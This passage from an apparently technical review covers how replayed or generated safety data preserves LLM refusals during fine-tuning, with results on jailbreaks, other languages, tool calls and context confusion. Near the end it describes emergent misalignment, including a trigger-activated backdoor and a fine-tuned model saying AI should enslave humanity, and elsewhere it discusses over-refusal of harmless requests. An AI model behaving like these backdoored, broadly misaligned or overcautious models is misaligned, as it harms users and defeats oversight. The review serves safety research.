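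Some of these revisions are questionable. Fang and colleagues' main example of a failure is Llama 3 agreeing to describe a murder scene vividly for a crime novel, which many people would consider a legitimate request. Training the model to refuse it lowers the measured harm but may also make the model less useful to novelists. Fang and colleagues measured harmful answers and task accuracy but not refusals of harmless requests, so their results don't show how often the model refused such requests.

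### Query shift and response error

Generated data can differ from the original alignment data in its prompts or in its responses, and Fang and colleagues show that the total difference is the sum of the two. As in the bound on the loss of safety, D_s and μ_s stand for the original prompts and responses, D̂ for the substitute prompts (here the generated ones) and P_θ for the aligned model's responses. The probability of a prompt and response together is a product, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two datasets splits into a sum:

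$$\log\frac{D_s(x)\,\mu_s(y\mid x)}{\hat D(x)\,P_\theta(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{D_s(x)}{\hat D(x)}+\log\frac{\mu_s(y\mid x)}{P_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

Averaging over the original data gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\Vert\,\text{generated})=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(D_s\Vert\hat D)}_{\text{query shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_s\Vert P_\theta)}_{\text{response error}}$$

Suppose half of the original prompts are about weapons and half are about fraud, but 90% of the prompts the model writes are about weapons and 10% are about fraud. Treating each topic as a single prompt, the query shift is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the original data always refuses and the model refuses 90% of the time, the response error is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. The total is 0.62. If the model wrote no prompts about fraud, the query shift would be infinite, which is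 a good reason to work through a list of topics when generating prompts.

Fang and colleagues argue that both terms are small in practice. For the prompts, they use MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two collections of text overlap. They compare samples of 10,000 examples with OLMo 2's real safety data.

| Part compared | GR-SAP, before filtering and revision | Aegis | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF |
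|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.455 | 0.316 | 0.309 | 0.252 |
| Responses | 0.646 | 0.219 | 0.265 | 0.249 |

The generated data is clearly closer to the original than any of the public datasets, but 0.455 is far from 1, so calling the query shift minimal seems too strong. For the response error, the only support is the general argument that language models can represent their training data well. Revised answers also no longer follow P_θ, so the formula describes only the unrevised data, which turned out to be less useful.

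### GR-SAP on four models

The following table gives the percentage of harmful responses after fine-tuning, averaged over five harmless tasks, with safety data making up 10% of the training set.

| Safety data | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.60 | 3.73 | 12.39 | 37.25 |
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| BeaverTails | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
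| Aegis | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| Real alignment data | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| GR-SAP | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

GR-SAP is the only one of the three substitutes that improved on fine-tuning without safety data for every model. Its lead over Aegis is large for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. For Qwen2.5 the lead is about one point, well within the variation between runs with Aegis, and Aegis did slightly better for Mistral. Task accuracy mostly changed by less than a point, but Mistral's accuracy on a pronoun-resolution task fell from 82.4% to 73.1%. Its three runs on that task differed widely, however.

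On OLMo 2, generated data preserved safety as well as the real alignment data did. But fine-tuning without any safety data raised the model's share of harmful responses by only about a third of a percentage point, so the test could hardly distinguish an adequate substitute from an excellent one. A better test would use a model that has public alignment data and loses much of its safety in fine-tuning.

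The experiment also used WildGuard both to select answers for revision and to evaluate the fine-tuned models, so GR-SAP partly trained the models to produce answers that WildGuard would rate as safe. Fang and colleagues compared WildGuard with Llama Guard, but only on models before fine-tuning. The two classifiers ranked the models in the same order, but their estimates of Mistral's share of harmful responses differed, at 37.3% and 23.6%.

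To find out which parts of the method matter, Fang and colleagues added the filters one at a time, then either excluded or revised the unsafe answers.

| Processing | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 5.91 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.54 | 5.72 |
| Deduplication | 0.55 | 6.24 |
| Relevance filter | 0.57 | 5.99 |
| Exclusion of unsafe answers | 0.55 | 4.99 |
| Revision of unsafe answers | 0.50 | 0.58 |

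The filters made no measurable difference to safety, given that repeated Llama 3 runs varied by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points. The other processing steps also had little effect on OLMo 2, because nearly all its answers were already safe and the unprocessed data was enough to keep it at its original safety level. For Llama 3, unprocessed data was barely better than no replay. Excluding unsafe answers recovered about half of the safety lost during fine-tuning, and revising them made the model much safer than it was before fine-tuning.

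### When a model's own answers make things worse

Zhang and colleagues tested a related method called Self-Distill, which takes the prompts from a public safety dataset and has the target model rewrite the reference answers in its own words. As in their other comparisons, they used one safety example for every hundred task examples. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) in percent over seven tasks.

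| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails, original answers | BeaverTails, own answers | Aegis, original answers | Aegis, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 20.2 | 59.2 | 21.5 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 19.1 | 50.1 | 35.4 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Mistral | 78.8 | 88.3 | 82.2 | 37.8 | 39.9 |

With Qwen2.5, the model's rewritten answers were worse than no safety data, whichever dataset they came from. The gap could be due to chance for Aegis, but not for BeaverTails. For all three models, the rewritten answers were better than BeaverTails' original answers and worse than Aegis's. Rewriting apparently pulls the data toward the model's existing behavior, which helps if the original answers were bad and hurts if they were good.

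GR-SAP helped Qwen2.5 when Self-Distill did not. Unlike Self-Distill, GR-SAP has the model write its own prompts, and it checks the answers and revises the unsafe ones. Most of the evidence suggests that the second difference explains the result. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 had written every prompt itself, but the data had almost no effect until revision replaced the unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues kept the prompts within each dataset the same, and changing the answers moved Llama3's ASR by as much as 38 points.

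*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses public prompts but checks the answers. It is designed for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The method puts an instruction to refuse in front of each harmful prompt, lets the model respond, and keeps only responses that Llama Guard accepts. The model answers harmless prompts without the instruction. The training data omits the instruction, so the model learns to refuse without it. GR-SAP's revision step is nearly the same but applies only to answers that have already failed.

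The prompts came from SafeChain, a public dataset whose answers a larger model had written. Training Qwen3-1.7B on SafeChain's answers lowered its share of harmful responses on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 52.7% to 47.3%, while training it on its own checked answers lowered the share to 28.7%. On another test, StrongREJECT, SafeChain's answers raised the share from 36.1% to 57.5%, while the model's own lowered it to 9.6%. The average score on reasoning problems fell by four points with SafeChain's answers and by half a point with the model's own. Over-refusal stayed at 2% or below in both cases.

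These experiments repaired existing models without mixing in a new task, but they show that the prompts don't have to be written by the model. A more direct test would be to take Aegis prompts, have Qwen2.5 answer them, revise the unsafe answers, and compare the result with GR-SAP at the same ratio. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues ran this test.

Zhang and colleagues tried GR-SAP data in their own setup. A random sample reduced Qwen2.5's ASR to 10.0%, lower than random Aegis examples did. Llama3's ASR was 12.0%, which was worse than with random Aegis examples and much worse than in Fang and colleagues' results. Zhang and colleagues used a tenth as much safety data, LoRA and a learning rate 100 times higher, so some difference was likely. They also drew the examples at random, whereas Fang and colleagues made sure that up to half were prompts the model had originally got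 wrong. When Zhang and colleagues instead selected examples with DataRx, which favors prompts the model handles badly, Llama3's ASR fell to 3.4%. The source of the prompts may matter less than whether the sample includes enough that the model handles badly.

### Why a model's own words disturb it less

Researchers call data on-policy when the current version of the model being trained wrote the responses. Replay data from the aligned starting model is on-policy only when training begins, but a short calculation shows why it makes a good anchor throughout. If π₀ is the starting model and π_θ the model in training, the average loss on responses sampled from π₀ is

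$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert\pi_\theta)+H(\pi_0)$$

The entropy of the starting model's responses, H, does not depend on θ, so the loss is lowest, and its average gradient is zero, when π_θ matches π₀ exactly. Replay therefore changes the model only once it has drifted from π₀, as in Dark Experience Replay. Replay also preserves every unsafe answer in π₀, so replaying unchecked responses suits OLMo 2 better than Mistral.

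Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested this idea on general abilities. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, while penalizing the KL divergence from the original model on replayed text. The penalty nearly eliminated forgetting on three tests of knowledge and science, and it worked equally well on text the model had generated and on a public substitute for its pretraining data. When they instead trained the model to imitate the substitute text in the usual way, it forgot more than it did without replay.

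Their explanation is that ordinary training on text from another source teaches the model a new distribution, while the KL penalty uses the text only to compare the two models. This suggests that a trainer who has public safety prompts but doubts the answers could record the aligned model's probabilities, as Dark Experience Replay does, instead of imitating the dataset. However, the experiment did not measure refusals. Marek and colleagues generated their replay text by giving the model only a start marker, which produced things like the openings of medical papers and programs. Such text probably contains few refusals to preserve.

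*Replay on Demand* (2026) used a public corpus in place of Qwen3.5's unavailable pretraining data and substantially reduced forgetting. However, loss on the substitute data was a less reliable measure of what the model had forgotten on actual tasks. Similarly, a low loss on generated refusals might not mean that the model has retained the original ones.

The model can also write its own task data, and the evidence for this is stronger. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own current attempts (on-policy data). They measured the average drop in performance on other tasks, including two safety tests. On an arithmetic game, fine-tuning improved Llama 3.1 8B by 25.5 points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 36.4 points, while reinforcement learning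 improved it by 60.4 points with no average drop on the other tasks. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference in most cases, so they attribute the better retention to the on-policy data.

Their explanation uses a simplified model whose responses form two clusters, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Fine-tuning on outside answers trains the model to give probability to all of them, and some of that probability comes from the old cluster. Reinforcement learning only reweights responses the model already gives, so it can shift the new cluster without changing the old one. If the responses form only one cluster, reinforcement learning causes slightly more forgetting than fine-tuning on outside answers.

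In their experiments, the model still forgot a great deal when the starting model wrote all the task answers and the trainers kept the correct ones. Forgetting became mild or disappeared only when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass. This finding is more relevant to revised refusals, which teach the model something new, than to generated replay. Keeping only correct answers changes the distribution, so the average gradient is no longer zero and training changes the model's behavior. Task data is meant to do this, but replay data is meant to preserve the starting model's behavior, so the starting model is the right source for it.

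Safety training can also be fully on-policy. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Erichson and Dong, 2026), the model in training writes its own responses, and a frozen copy given extra safety instructions supplies the target probability of every token. This balanced safety and reasoning better than training on a fixed set of the model's own responses, with the largest gains on small models (8.9 points on one with 1.5 billion parameters). However, the model has to keep generating text throughout training. Lee and colleagues' fixed dataset came close to the results of such methods on their smallest model in much less time.

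### Flaws that build up over repeated updates

A model in use may go through many rounds of fine-tuning. If the trainer generates new replay data from the latest version before each round, any damage from the last round enters the next round's safety data. Suppose each update causes the model to start answering 2% of the harmful requests it still refused. Training on unchecked replay data then reinforces these new answers along with the remaining refusals, and does not restore the lost refusals. After ten updates, the model answers 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of the harmful requests it originally refused.

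Rare behavior can also disappear by chance. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), the previous model generates 300 sequences before each new task, all starting from the same single token. If a behavior appears in 0.5% of such samples, there is a 22% chance that none of the 300 contains it, and the next model will then be less likely to produce it. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) treats this as a general property of training on generated data. A model's own samples give it no new information, so any change they cause in its predictions is a form of forgetting.

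The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. In the original work on deep generative replay, accuracy barely fell across the chain of five digit-recognition networks. Marek and colleagues taught a tiny language model four tasks in sequence, including addition and sorting digits. They generated new replay data from its latest version before each task, and the model forgot nothing. However, these tasks have clear right answers and the models had mastered them, while a safety-trained model with a 10% failure rate starts from a worse position.

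A robotics experiment comes closer to that situation. The model in *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) predicts both what a robot will see and what it should do, so it can generate complete runs of old tasks to replay. Unchecked, these runs worked far less well than real data, partly because the actions gradually stopped matching the scenes. They worked nearly as well as real data once each run was cut off at task completion and inconsistent runs were discarded. A model that had forgotten a task still generated convincing scenes, but its actions failed. By analogy, a language model might continue to write realistic harmful requests long after its answers to them had deteriorated, so the quality of the prompts would not show whether the replay data was good.

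The simplest protection is to generate the safety data once, from the original aligned model, and reuse it. Lee and colleagues do this with a frozen copy of the starting model. SSR keeps the synthetic examples from earlier stages and generates new ones only for the most recent task. Someone who has only a model that others have already fine-tuned can't use either method. They need to check the generated answers by some means other than that model, because it may no longer refuse everything it should.

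## Whether rehearsed behavior extends beyond the rehearsed examples

A few hundred safety examples can't cover every harmful request a deployed model will receive, so replay is useful only if it also preserves behavior that the examples don't contain. Rehearsed refusals carry over to new harmful requests phrased as plain questions, and in some tests to jailbreaks. They protect less well against harmful requests written in the format of the new task. Generic safety examples also do little to preserve judgment about privacy or fairness, where the right response is usually sound advice rather than a refusal. Refusal training can carry over to other languages and to tool use, but the evidence for this comes from teaching models to refuse, not from preserving refusals while models learn a new task.

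### What counts as generalizing

A model that has only memorized its safety examples has a low loss on them but handles every other request as it would have without replay. Counting refusals of unfamiliar requests doesn't reveal this, because the aligned model already refused many of them before fine-tuning. A better measure is how much of the lost safety replay saves, on requests absent from the safety data:

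$$\text{share saved}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{task data only}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{with replay}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{task data only}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{aligned model}}}$$

Suppose the aligned model answers 5% of these requests, fine-tuning raises that to 45%, and fine-tuning with replay raises it only to 15%. Replay then prevented 30 of the 40 percentage points of increase, so the share saved is 30/40, or 75%. If the model had only memorized the rehearsed examples, the share would be zero. A value above 100% means the model ended up safer than it started. The measure is unreliable when fine-tuning did little damage, because the denominator is then close to zero.

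Test requests can differ from the rehearsed ones in several ways, and success with one kind of difference doesn't guarantee success with another.

| What changes | Rehearsed example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Refusal to explain how to forge a check | The same request in other words |
| Kind of harm | Refusal about fraud | A request about weapons |
| Language | Refusal in English | The same request in Zulu |
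| Disguise | Refusal of a plain question | The same question inside a jailbreak |
| Number of turns | Refusal of a single message | A harmful request built up over several messages |
| Format | Refusal of a plain question | A harmful request written like the task data |
| Action | Written refusal | Not calling a tool for a harmful purpose |
| Value | Refusal | Advice that respects other people's privacy |

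### Overfitting to a small buffer

*On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* found that training repeatedly on a few stored examples helped, although Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had thought it obvious that this would make a network overfit to those examples. On four image benchmarks, storing one example of each class raised average accuracy by 9 to 17 points over ordinary sequential training.

One of its experiments shows when this works. A network learned to read handwritten digits with 85% accuracy and kept ten of the images, one for each digit. Further training on those ten images alone cut its accuracy to 40%. The researchers then trained it on the ten images together with a new task, reading digits rotated by some angle. The network still memorized the ten images, but at every angle it read the original digits better than a network trained on the new task alone. They attribute this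 to the new data limiting overfitting, because the weights also have to work for many other digits. This benefit disappeared when the rotation made the tasks conflict, since an upside-down 2 can look like a 5. Accuracy was then 30%, below the 40% reached after training on the ten images alone.

Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Rehearsal revealed*. Replay also beat ordinary training on all three of their image benchmarks, by 7 to 60 points. But when they mapped the loss around the final weights, they found that the network had settled at the edge of the region where its loss on the stored examples was low. At that point, its loss on new examples from the old task was already high.

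Verwimp and colleagues explain this by the balance between the gradients from the new task and the stored examples. The stored examples start with almost no loss, so the new task dominates the early updates and moves the weights until the loss on the stored examples starts to rise. The weights stop near that point, where the loss on a small sample poorly predicts the loss on the whole task. To test this, they added 10 or 20 updates on the stored examples alone after each new task, to move the weights away from that point. With 100 stored digits, this raised accuracy from 72.9% to 82.3%. With 1,000, accuracy rose by only 1.6 points.

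The two papers make different comparisons, so they disagree less than they seem to. Replay preserves more safety behavior than no replay does, but the loss on the replayed examples overstates how much. A trainer should therefore test on safety examples kept out of training. The extra updates also resemble the short round of safety training that other researchers use to restore refusals, so combining that round with replay may be worthwhile.

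These networks learned from small sets of images. A pretrained language model probably learns more from each safety example, partly because refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the response. Alssum and colleagues greatly reduced the attack success rate (ASR) with 50 safety examples, and they measured it on benchmarks separate from the training data. This is good evidence that rehearsed refusals extend to new wording, at least for direct requests.

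### Harmful requests that look like math problems

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, tested how well the same safety examples worked on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of request. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with or without 2,483 safety examples written by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues. In the runs with safety data, the model saw each of the roughly 7,500 math problems six times and each safety example once, so r, the safety share of the examples seen in training, was about 5%.

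Most of the safety examples are direct, one-sentence requests for help with something harmful. Two of the test sets, AdvBench and DirectHarm4, contain much the same kind of request. The third, GSM-Danger, has 100 prompts written by GPT-4 that begin like a GSM8K problem and end with a harmful request. One begins with a calculation of how much beer to buy for a party and ends with a request for a post urging the guests to compete at drunk driving.

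The table gives ASR in percent for three prompt templates, which are the fixed text around each user's message. In each row, the template is the same in training and testing.

| Template | DirectHarm4: before | Math only | Math and safety | GSM-Danger: before | Math only | Math and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 2.75 | 11.00 | 0.25 | 4 | 22 | 14 |
| Alpaca's instructions | 4.75 | 46.42 | 1.25 | 4 | 41 | 13 |
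| Safety prompt | 0.75 | 15.75 | 2.50 | 0 | 38 | 12 |

With safety examples mixed into fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was zero on AdvBench and at most 2.5% on DirectHarm4. On GSM-Danger it stayed between 12% and 14%, well above its level before fine-tuning. The safety examples prevented 44% of the rise in ASR on GSM-Danger with the plain template, 76% with Alpaca's and 68% with the safety prompt, so the refusals generalized only partly.

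The test is narrow, since every GSM-Danger prompt ends with a variation on the same request, for a social media post that encourages dangerous behavior. The results with safety data also come from a single run. With only 100 prompts, the drop from 22% to 14% could be chance, though the other two drops are too large for that. Lyu and colleagues wrote the safety examples as plain requests. Rewriting some of them as math problems, as Eiras, Petrov and colleagues later proposed, would be the obvious next step.

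"Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning" proposes changing the prompt template between training and deployment, a method it calls "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". The trainer fine-tunes the model without a safety prompt, then adds one when the model is deployed to users. This goes against the usual advice to keep training and deployment as similar as possible, but the difference is useful here because fine-tuning weakens refusals most for inputs that look like the training data, and the safety prompt makes users' inputs look different.

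When the model was fine-tuned with the plain template and deployed with the safety prompt, ASR on DirectHarm4 was 1.8%, compared with 15.8% when it used the safety prompt for both. It solved 30.0% of the math problems instead of 33.5%, still far above the 20.3% it solved with the plain template before fine-tuning. With the same change of template, ASR on GSM-Danger was 5% without safety examples and 4% with them, so changing the template protected the model better than adding 2,483 safety examples had.

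This remedy doesn't make the refusals generalize better. The model remains unsafe under its training template, which resembles conditional misalignment, where bad behavior appears only when a prompt contains cues from harmful training data. Anyone who controls the prompt can leave out the safety text. The remedy also held up less well against an automated attack that searches for text strings that break refusals. With the safety prompt in place, the attack succeeded 2% of the time before fine-tuning and 15% afterward.

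### New kinds of harm, jailbreaks and long conversations

Refusals seem to transfer well between kinds of harm. In the one-example repairs by Zhang, He and colleagues, a single refusal about bypassing security checks restored refusals on a test set covering 11 categories. The SPARD experiments showed that broad coverage still helps when the task data is poisoned. A stricter test would remove one category from the safety data and measure the share saved on that category.

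Some evidence suggests that replay also protects against jailbreaks. The Llama3 model that Fang and colleagues trained on grade-school math with r = 0.1 ended up safer than before fine-tuning on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, so the share saved was over 100%. The safety examples that Pham and colleagues added to Alpaca also sharply lowered ASR on adversarially modified requests.

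Both tests use fixed sets of prompts, while a determined attacker keeps trying new ones until something works. Lyu and colleagues ran an automated search that comes closer to this, but only on models trained without safety examples, so it doesn't show whether replay would have helped.

Conversations with several turns may be harder to protect. If a model has already given three helpful answers that lead up to a harmful request, those answers may push it toward compliance, much as a harmful opening does within a single response. Safety examples that refuse an isolated question don't rehearse that situation. This is only an inference from how refusals work, and it should be tested directly with safety examples that refuse partway through a conversation.

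### Other languages

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, trained models to refuse harmful requests in 44 languages and tested them in 16 others. They replaced the harmful words in 2,000 harmful English prompts with blanks, translated the templates, and filled the blanks with harmful or harmless terms. They trained the models on a mix of refusals, helpful answers and general instruction data, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO). The test requests came from a separate source, HarmBench. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) in percent, excluding English.

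| Model | Trained languages: before | After | New languages: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

Safety improved almost as much in the new languages as in the trained ones. For Olmo, refusals of harmless requests in languages other than English also rose, from 2.7% to 19.8%, so some of its lower attack success rate reflects general caution. These refusals barely rose for Llama and fell for Apertus, so the evidence of transfer is stronger for those models.

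The averages obscure poor results in some languages. Apertus improved only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. Olmo became much less safe in Amharic, going from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was one of the training languages. Similarity between languages doesn't fully explain these differences, because Apertus improved from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque, which has no known relatives.

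Most safety data is in English, so it matters for replay whether English refusals alone would carry over to other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that they carry over unevenly. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) compares several mixtures of languages, including English alone and an equal mix of 12. But the English set has 2,889 examples and the equal mix has 34,668, so this comparison can't separate the effect of language from that of data size.

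Evidence from models' internal activity suggests in which languages English safety examples might work. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that controls refusal. Removing the direction found with English prompts made the model comply with nearly all harmful requests in English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Removing the Belarusian direction worked almost as well. The model was already badly aligned in Bashkir and Tajik, and removing the directions found with prompts in those two languages had no measurable effect in any language.

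If well-aligned languages share one mechanism for refusing, English safety examples could help preserve it for all of them. In a language where the model already rarely refused, replay has little to preserve, and the model needs new safety training. The language of the task data also affects safety. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) used harmless data in nine languages and found that compliance with adversarial requests rose as much as fourfold in some combinations of training and test language. A trainer who tests only in English could miss that damage, whether or not they use replay.

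### From written refusals to tool calls

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by opening web pages or running code, so it can do harm before it writes any answer. Training a model on harmless agent tasks can weaken its safety. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), such training raised the success rate of harmful requests on a coding test by 28% and lowered refusals by 17%. The damage may depend on the kind of training, since *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents can keep earlier safety training when developers later train them to be more helpful.

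*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) examined whether written refusals carry over to tool use. The researchers gave seven open models a tool for reading web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with a relevant link. In about a third of the cases where a model opened the page, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn, so someone who read only the text would have thought the model had declined.

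They then fine-tuned each model on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless examples, none of which involved tools. The share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. The models had previously called the tool for 70% to 90% of harmful requests, so they still made many harmful calls. The models also still opened the page for at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

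The results for the other four models were inconclusive. Two stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, one produced repeated tool-call tokens, and one used the tool less often for both harmless and harmful requests. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, so the exact figures may not replicate. Safety behavior learned from text can evidently transfer to tool use, but anyone fine-tuning an agent should still include safety examples in which the model declines to make the call.

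Counting how often a model opens the page isn't enough to judge its safety. Before the refusal training, Mistral-7B opened the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but when it didn't open the page, it gave harmful answers from memory nearly two-thirds of the time.

### Context confusion

Generic safety examples fail most clearly when advice is good in one setting and bad in another. For example, a wildlife researcher should usually keep raw sound recordings because they may later reveal something new, but a company that sells smart-home devices shouldn't treat recordings of people's homes the same way. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) showed that training a model on advice like the researcher's can make it give the same advice to the company.

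They created three sets of 1,000 questions and answers with GPT-5.6 Sol. One was about choosing animals by sex for breeding, another was about keeping or sharing data in research, and the third described risky or violent acts such as boxing, combat and animals leaping from cliffs. Every answer was appropriate in its setting, and they removed the few that an automated judge considered misaligned. For each set, they also wrote 1,000 test questions from a setting where the same behavior would be wrong. These covered equal treatment of people, users' privacy and human safety, respectively. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers before and after fine-tuning, averaged over three runs.

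| Model | Equality: before | After | Privacy: before | After | Physical safety: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 | 34.4 | 1.0 | 11.9 | 6.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 | 29.2 | 0.2 | 15.3 | 6.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 | 43.6 | 2.4 | 31.2 | 25.8 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4 | 51.1 | 2.2 | 28.2 | 20.9 | 27.2 |

The judge was probably not just penalizing a change in style. The fine-tuned models did give short answers, and in the examples that Bakman and colleagues print, the judge often cites missing safeguards. But models trained on the research-data answers gave misaligned answers to only 2.0% to 5.3% of the equality questions, and a general habit of leaving out caveats should have affected those questions much more.

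This narrowness also makes the problem hard to notice. On a standard test for emergent misalignment, no fine-tuned model gave more than 2% misaligned answers. Rewording the test questions reduced the effect in some cases but didn't remove it, so shared vocabulary is only part of the cause.

Bakman and colleagues then tried replay, adding between 500 and 4,000 examples labeled safe from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF-QA to the 1,000 training examples. They also tried the 2,483 examples that Lyu and colleagues had used. On the privacy questions, misalignment stayed high for all four models and didn't fall steadily as safety data increased. With 4,000 safety examples, r was 80%. The Qwen models improved modestly on equality, but generic safety data didn't solve the problem there either.

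Targeted examples worked far better. Bakman and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write good answers to some of the test questions, mixed these into the training data, and tested the models on the remaining questions. Fifty examples (r = 4.8%) brought privacy misalignment back to its original level. The same recovery took 25 examples for equality. For physical safety, it took 50 for the Qwen models and 10 for the Llama models.

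The contrast fits the bound on the loss of safety, in which weighting the safety data more heavily doesn't reduce the error on prompts the data doesn't cover. Refusals of harmful requests contain little information about when a company should ask for consent. But the targeted examples came from the same generated set as the test questions, so their success shows that a model can learn the boundary from a few cases of one kind, not that 50 privacy examples would protect against every privacy mistake.

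The same problem can occur in ordinary datasets. Bakman and colleagues selected 391 Dolly examples whose answers compare several options and choose one, such as an answer about which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. Training on these examples made models more willing to choose between groups of people, for instance when asked which kind of job applicant to avoid. Training on 391 random Dolly examples had a smaller effect.

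### Why similar questions shift together

Bakman and colleagues trace context confusion to how the model represents questions internally. If a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, changing the matrix by ΔW changes the output by hΔW. For two questions with inputs h₁ and h₂, these changes can't differ by much if the inputs are close:

$$\lVert h_1\Delta W-h_2\Delta W\rVert\le\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert\,\lVert\Delta W\rVert$$

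A question about storing wildlife recordings and one about storing household recordings have similar structures. In the original models, the internal states for a training question and a test question were almost as similar as those for two training questions. Fine-tuning then shifted the internal states for both kinds of question in similar directions.

To check whether this movement causes the bad advice, they measured the average shift at each layer l,

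$$s^l=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{train}}}\big[\hat h^l(x)-h^l(x)\big]$$

where h and ĥ are the states at the end of question x before and after fine-tuning. Adding this shift to the original model's states for the test questions produced far more misaligned answers than adding a random shift did. The fine-tuned behavior thus appeared without any change to the weights.

They also tried to prevent the transfer by making the model's internal representations of the training questions less similar to those of the test questions during fine-tuning. This substantially reduced misalignment in most settings. But the models also learned the training data less well, with a final loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94, so part of the improvement may come from weaker training.

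The internal directions associated with misaligned answers were nearly at right angles across the three subjects, whereas in emergent misalignment different harmful datasets produce similar directions. Generic safety data may have failed because the subjects shared no single tendency toward bad behavior that it could counteract.

Bakman and colleagues think the main practical difficulty is finding the vulnerable settings in advance. Their method of building test questions suggests a way to look for these settings. A trainer could sample the task data, ask a capable model where the same behavior would be wrong, and test the fine-tuned model on questions from those settings. Wherever it fails, the trainer could add a few dozen targeted examples to the next training run. The search would still miss any setting that neither the trainer nor the capable model thought of.

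## When good data is mixed with harmful training data

Context confusion can arise even when every training example is good advice. A malicious customer or careless supplier may also put plainly harmful examples in the task data. These can weaken refusals and make a model misbehave on subjects the examples don't cover. Mixing in good examples greatly reduces this wider misbehavior on standard test questions, but the misbehavior can return when a prompt resembles the harmful data.

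### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. Their dataset has 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contains a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them about the flaws.

The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper (2026). In an example of emergent misalignment, the fine-tuned version also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it might answer that AI should enslave humanity.

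*Emergent Misalignment*, the 2025 paper that first reported the effect, included two variations. In one, the users in the training data said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. In the other, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Its wider misbehavior also appeared only with the trigger, so testing without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

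One explanation is that the harmful examples make the model take on a bad character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this character in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. A model learns many characters in pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes a bad character more likely because that lowers the loss, and the model also picks up the character's other habits.

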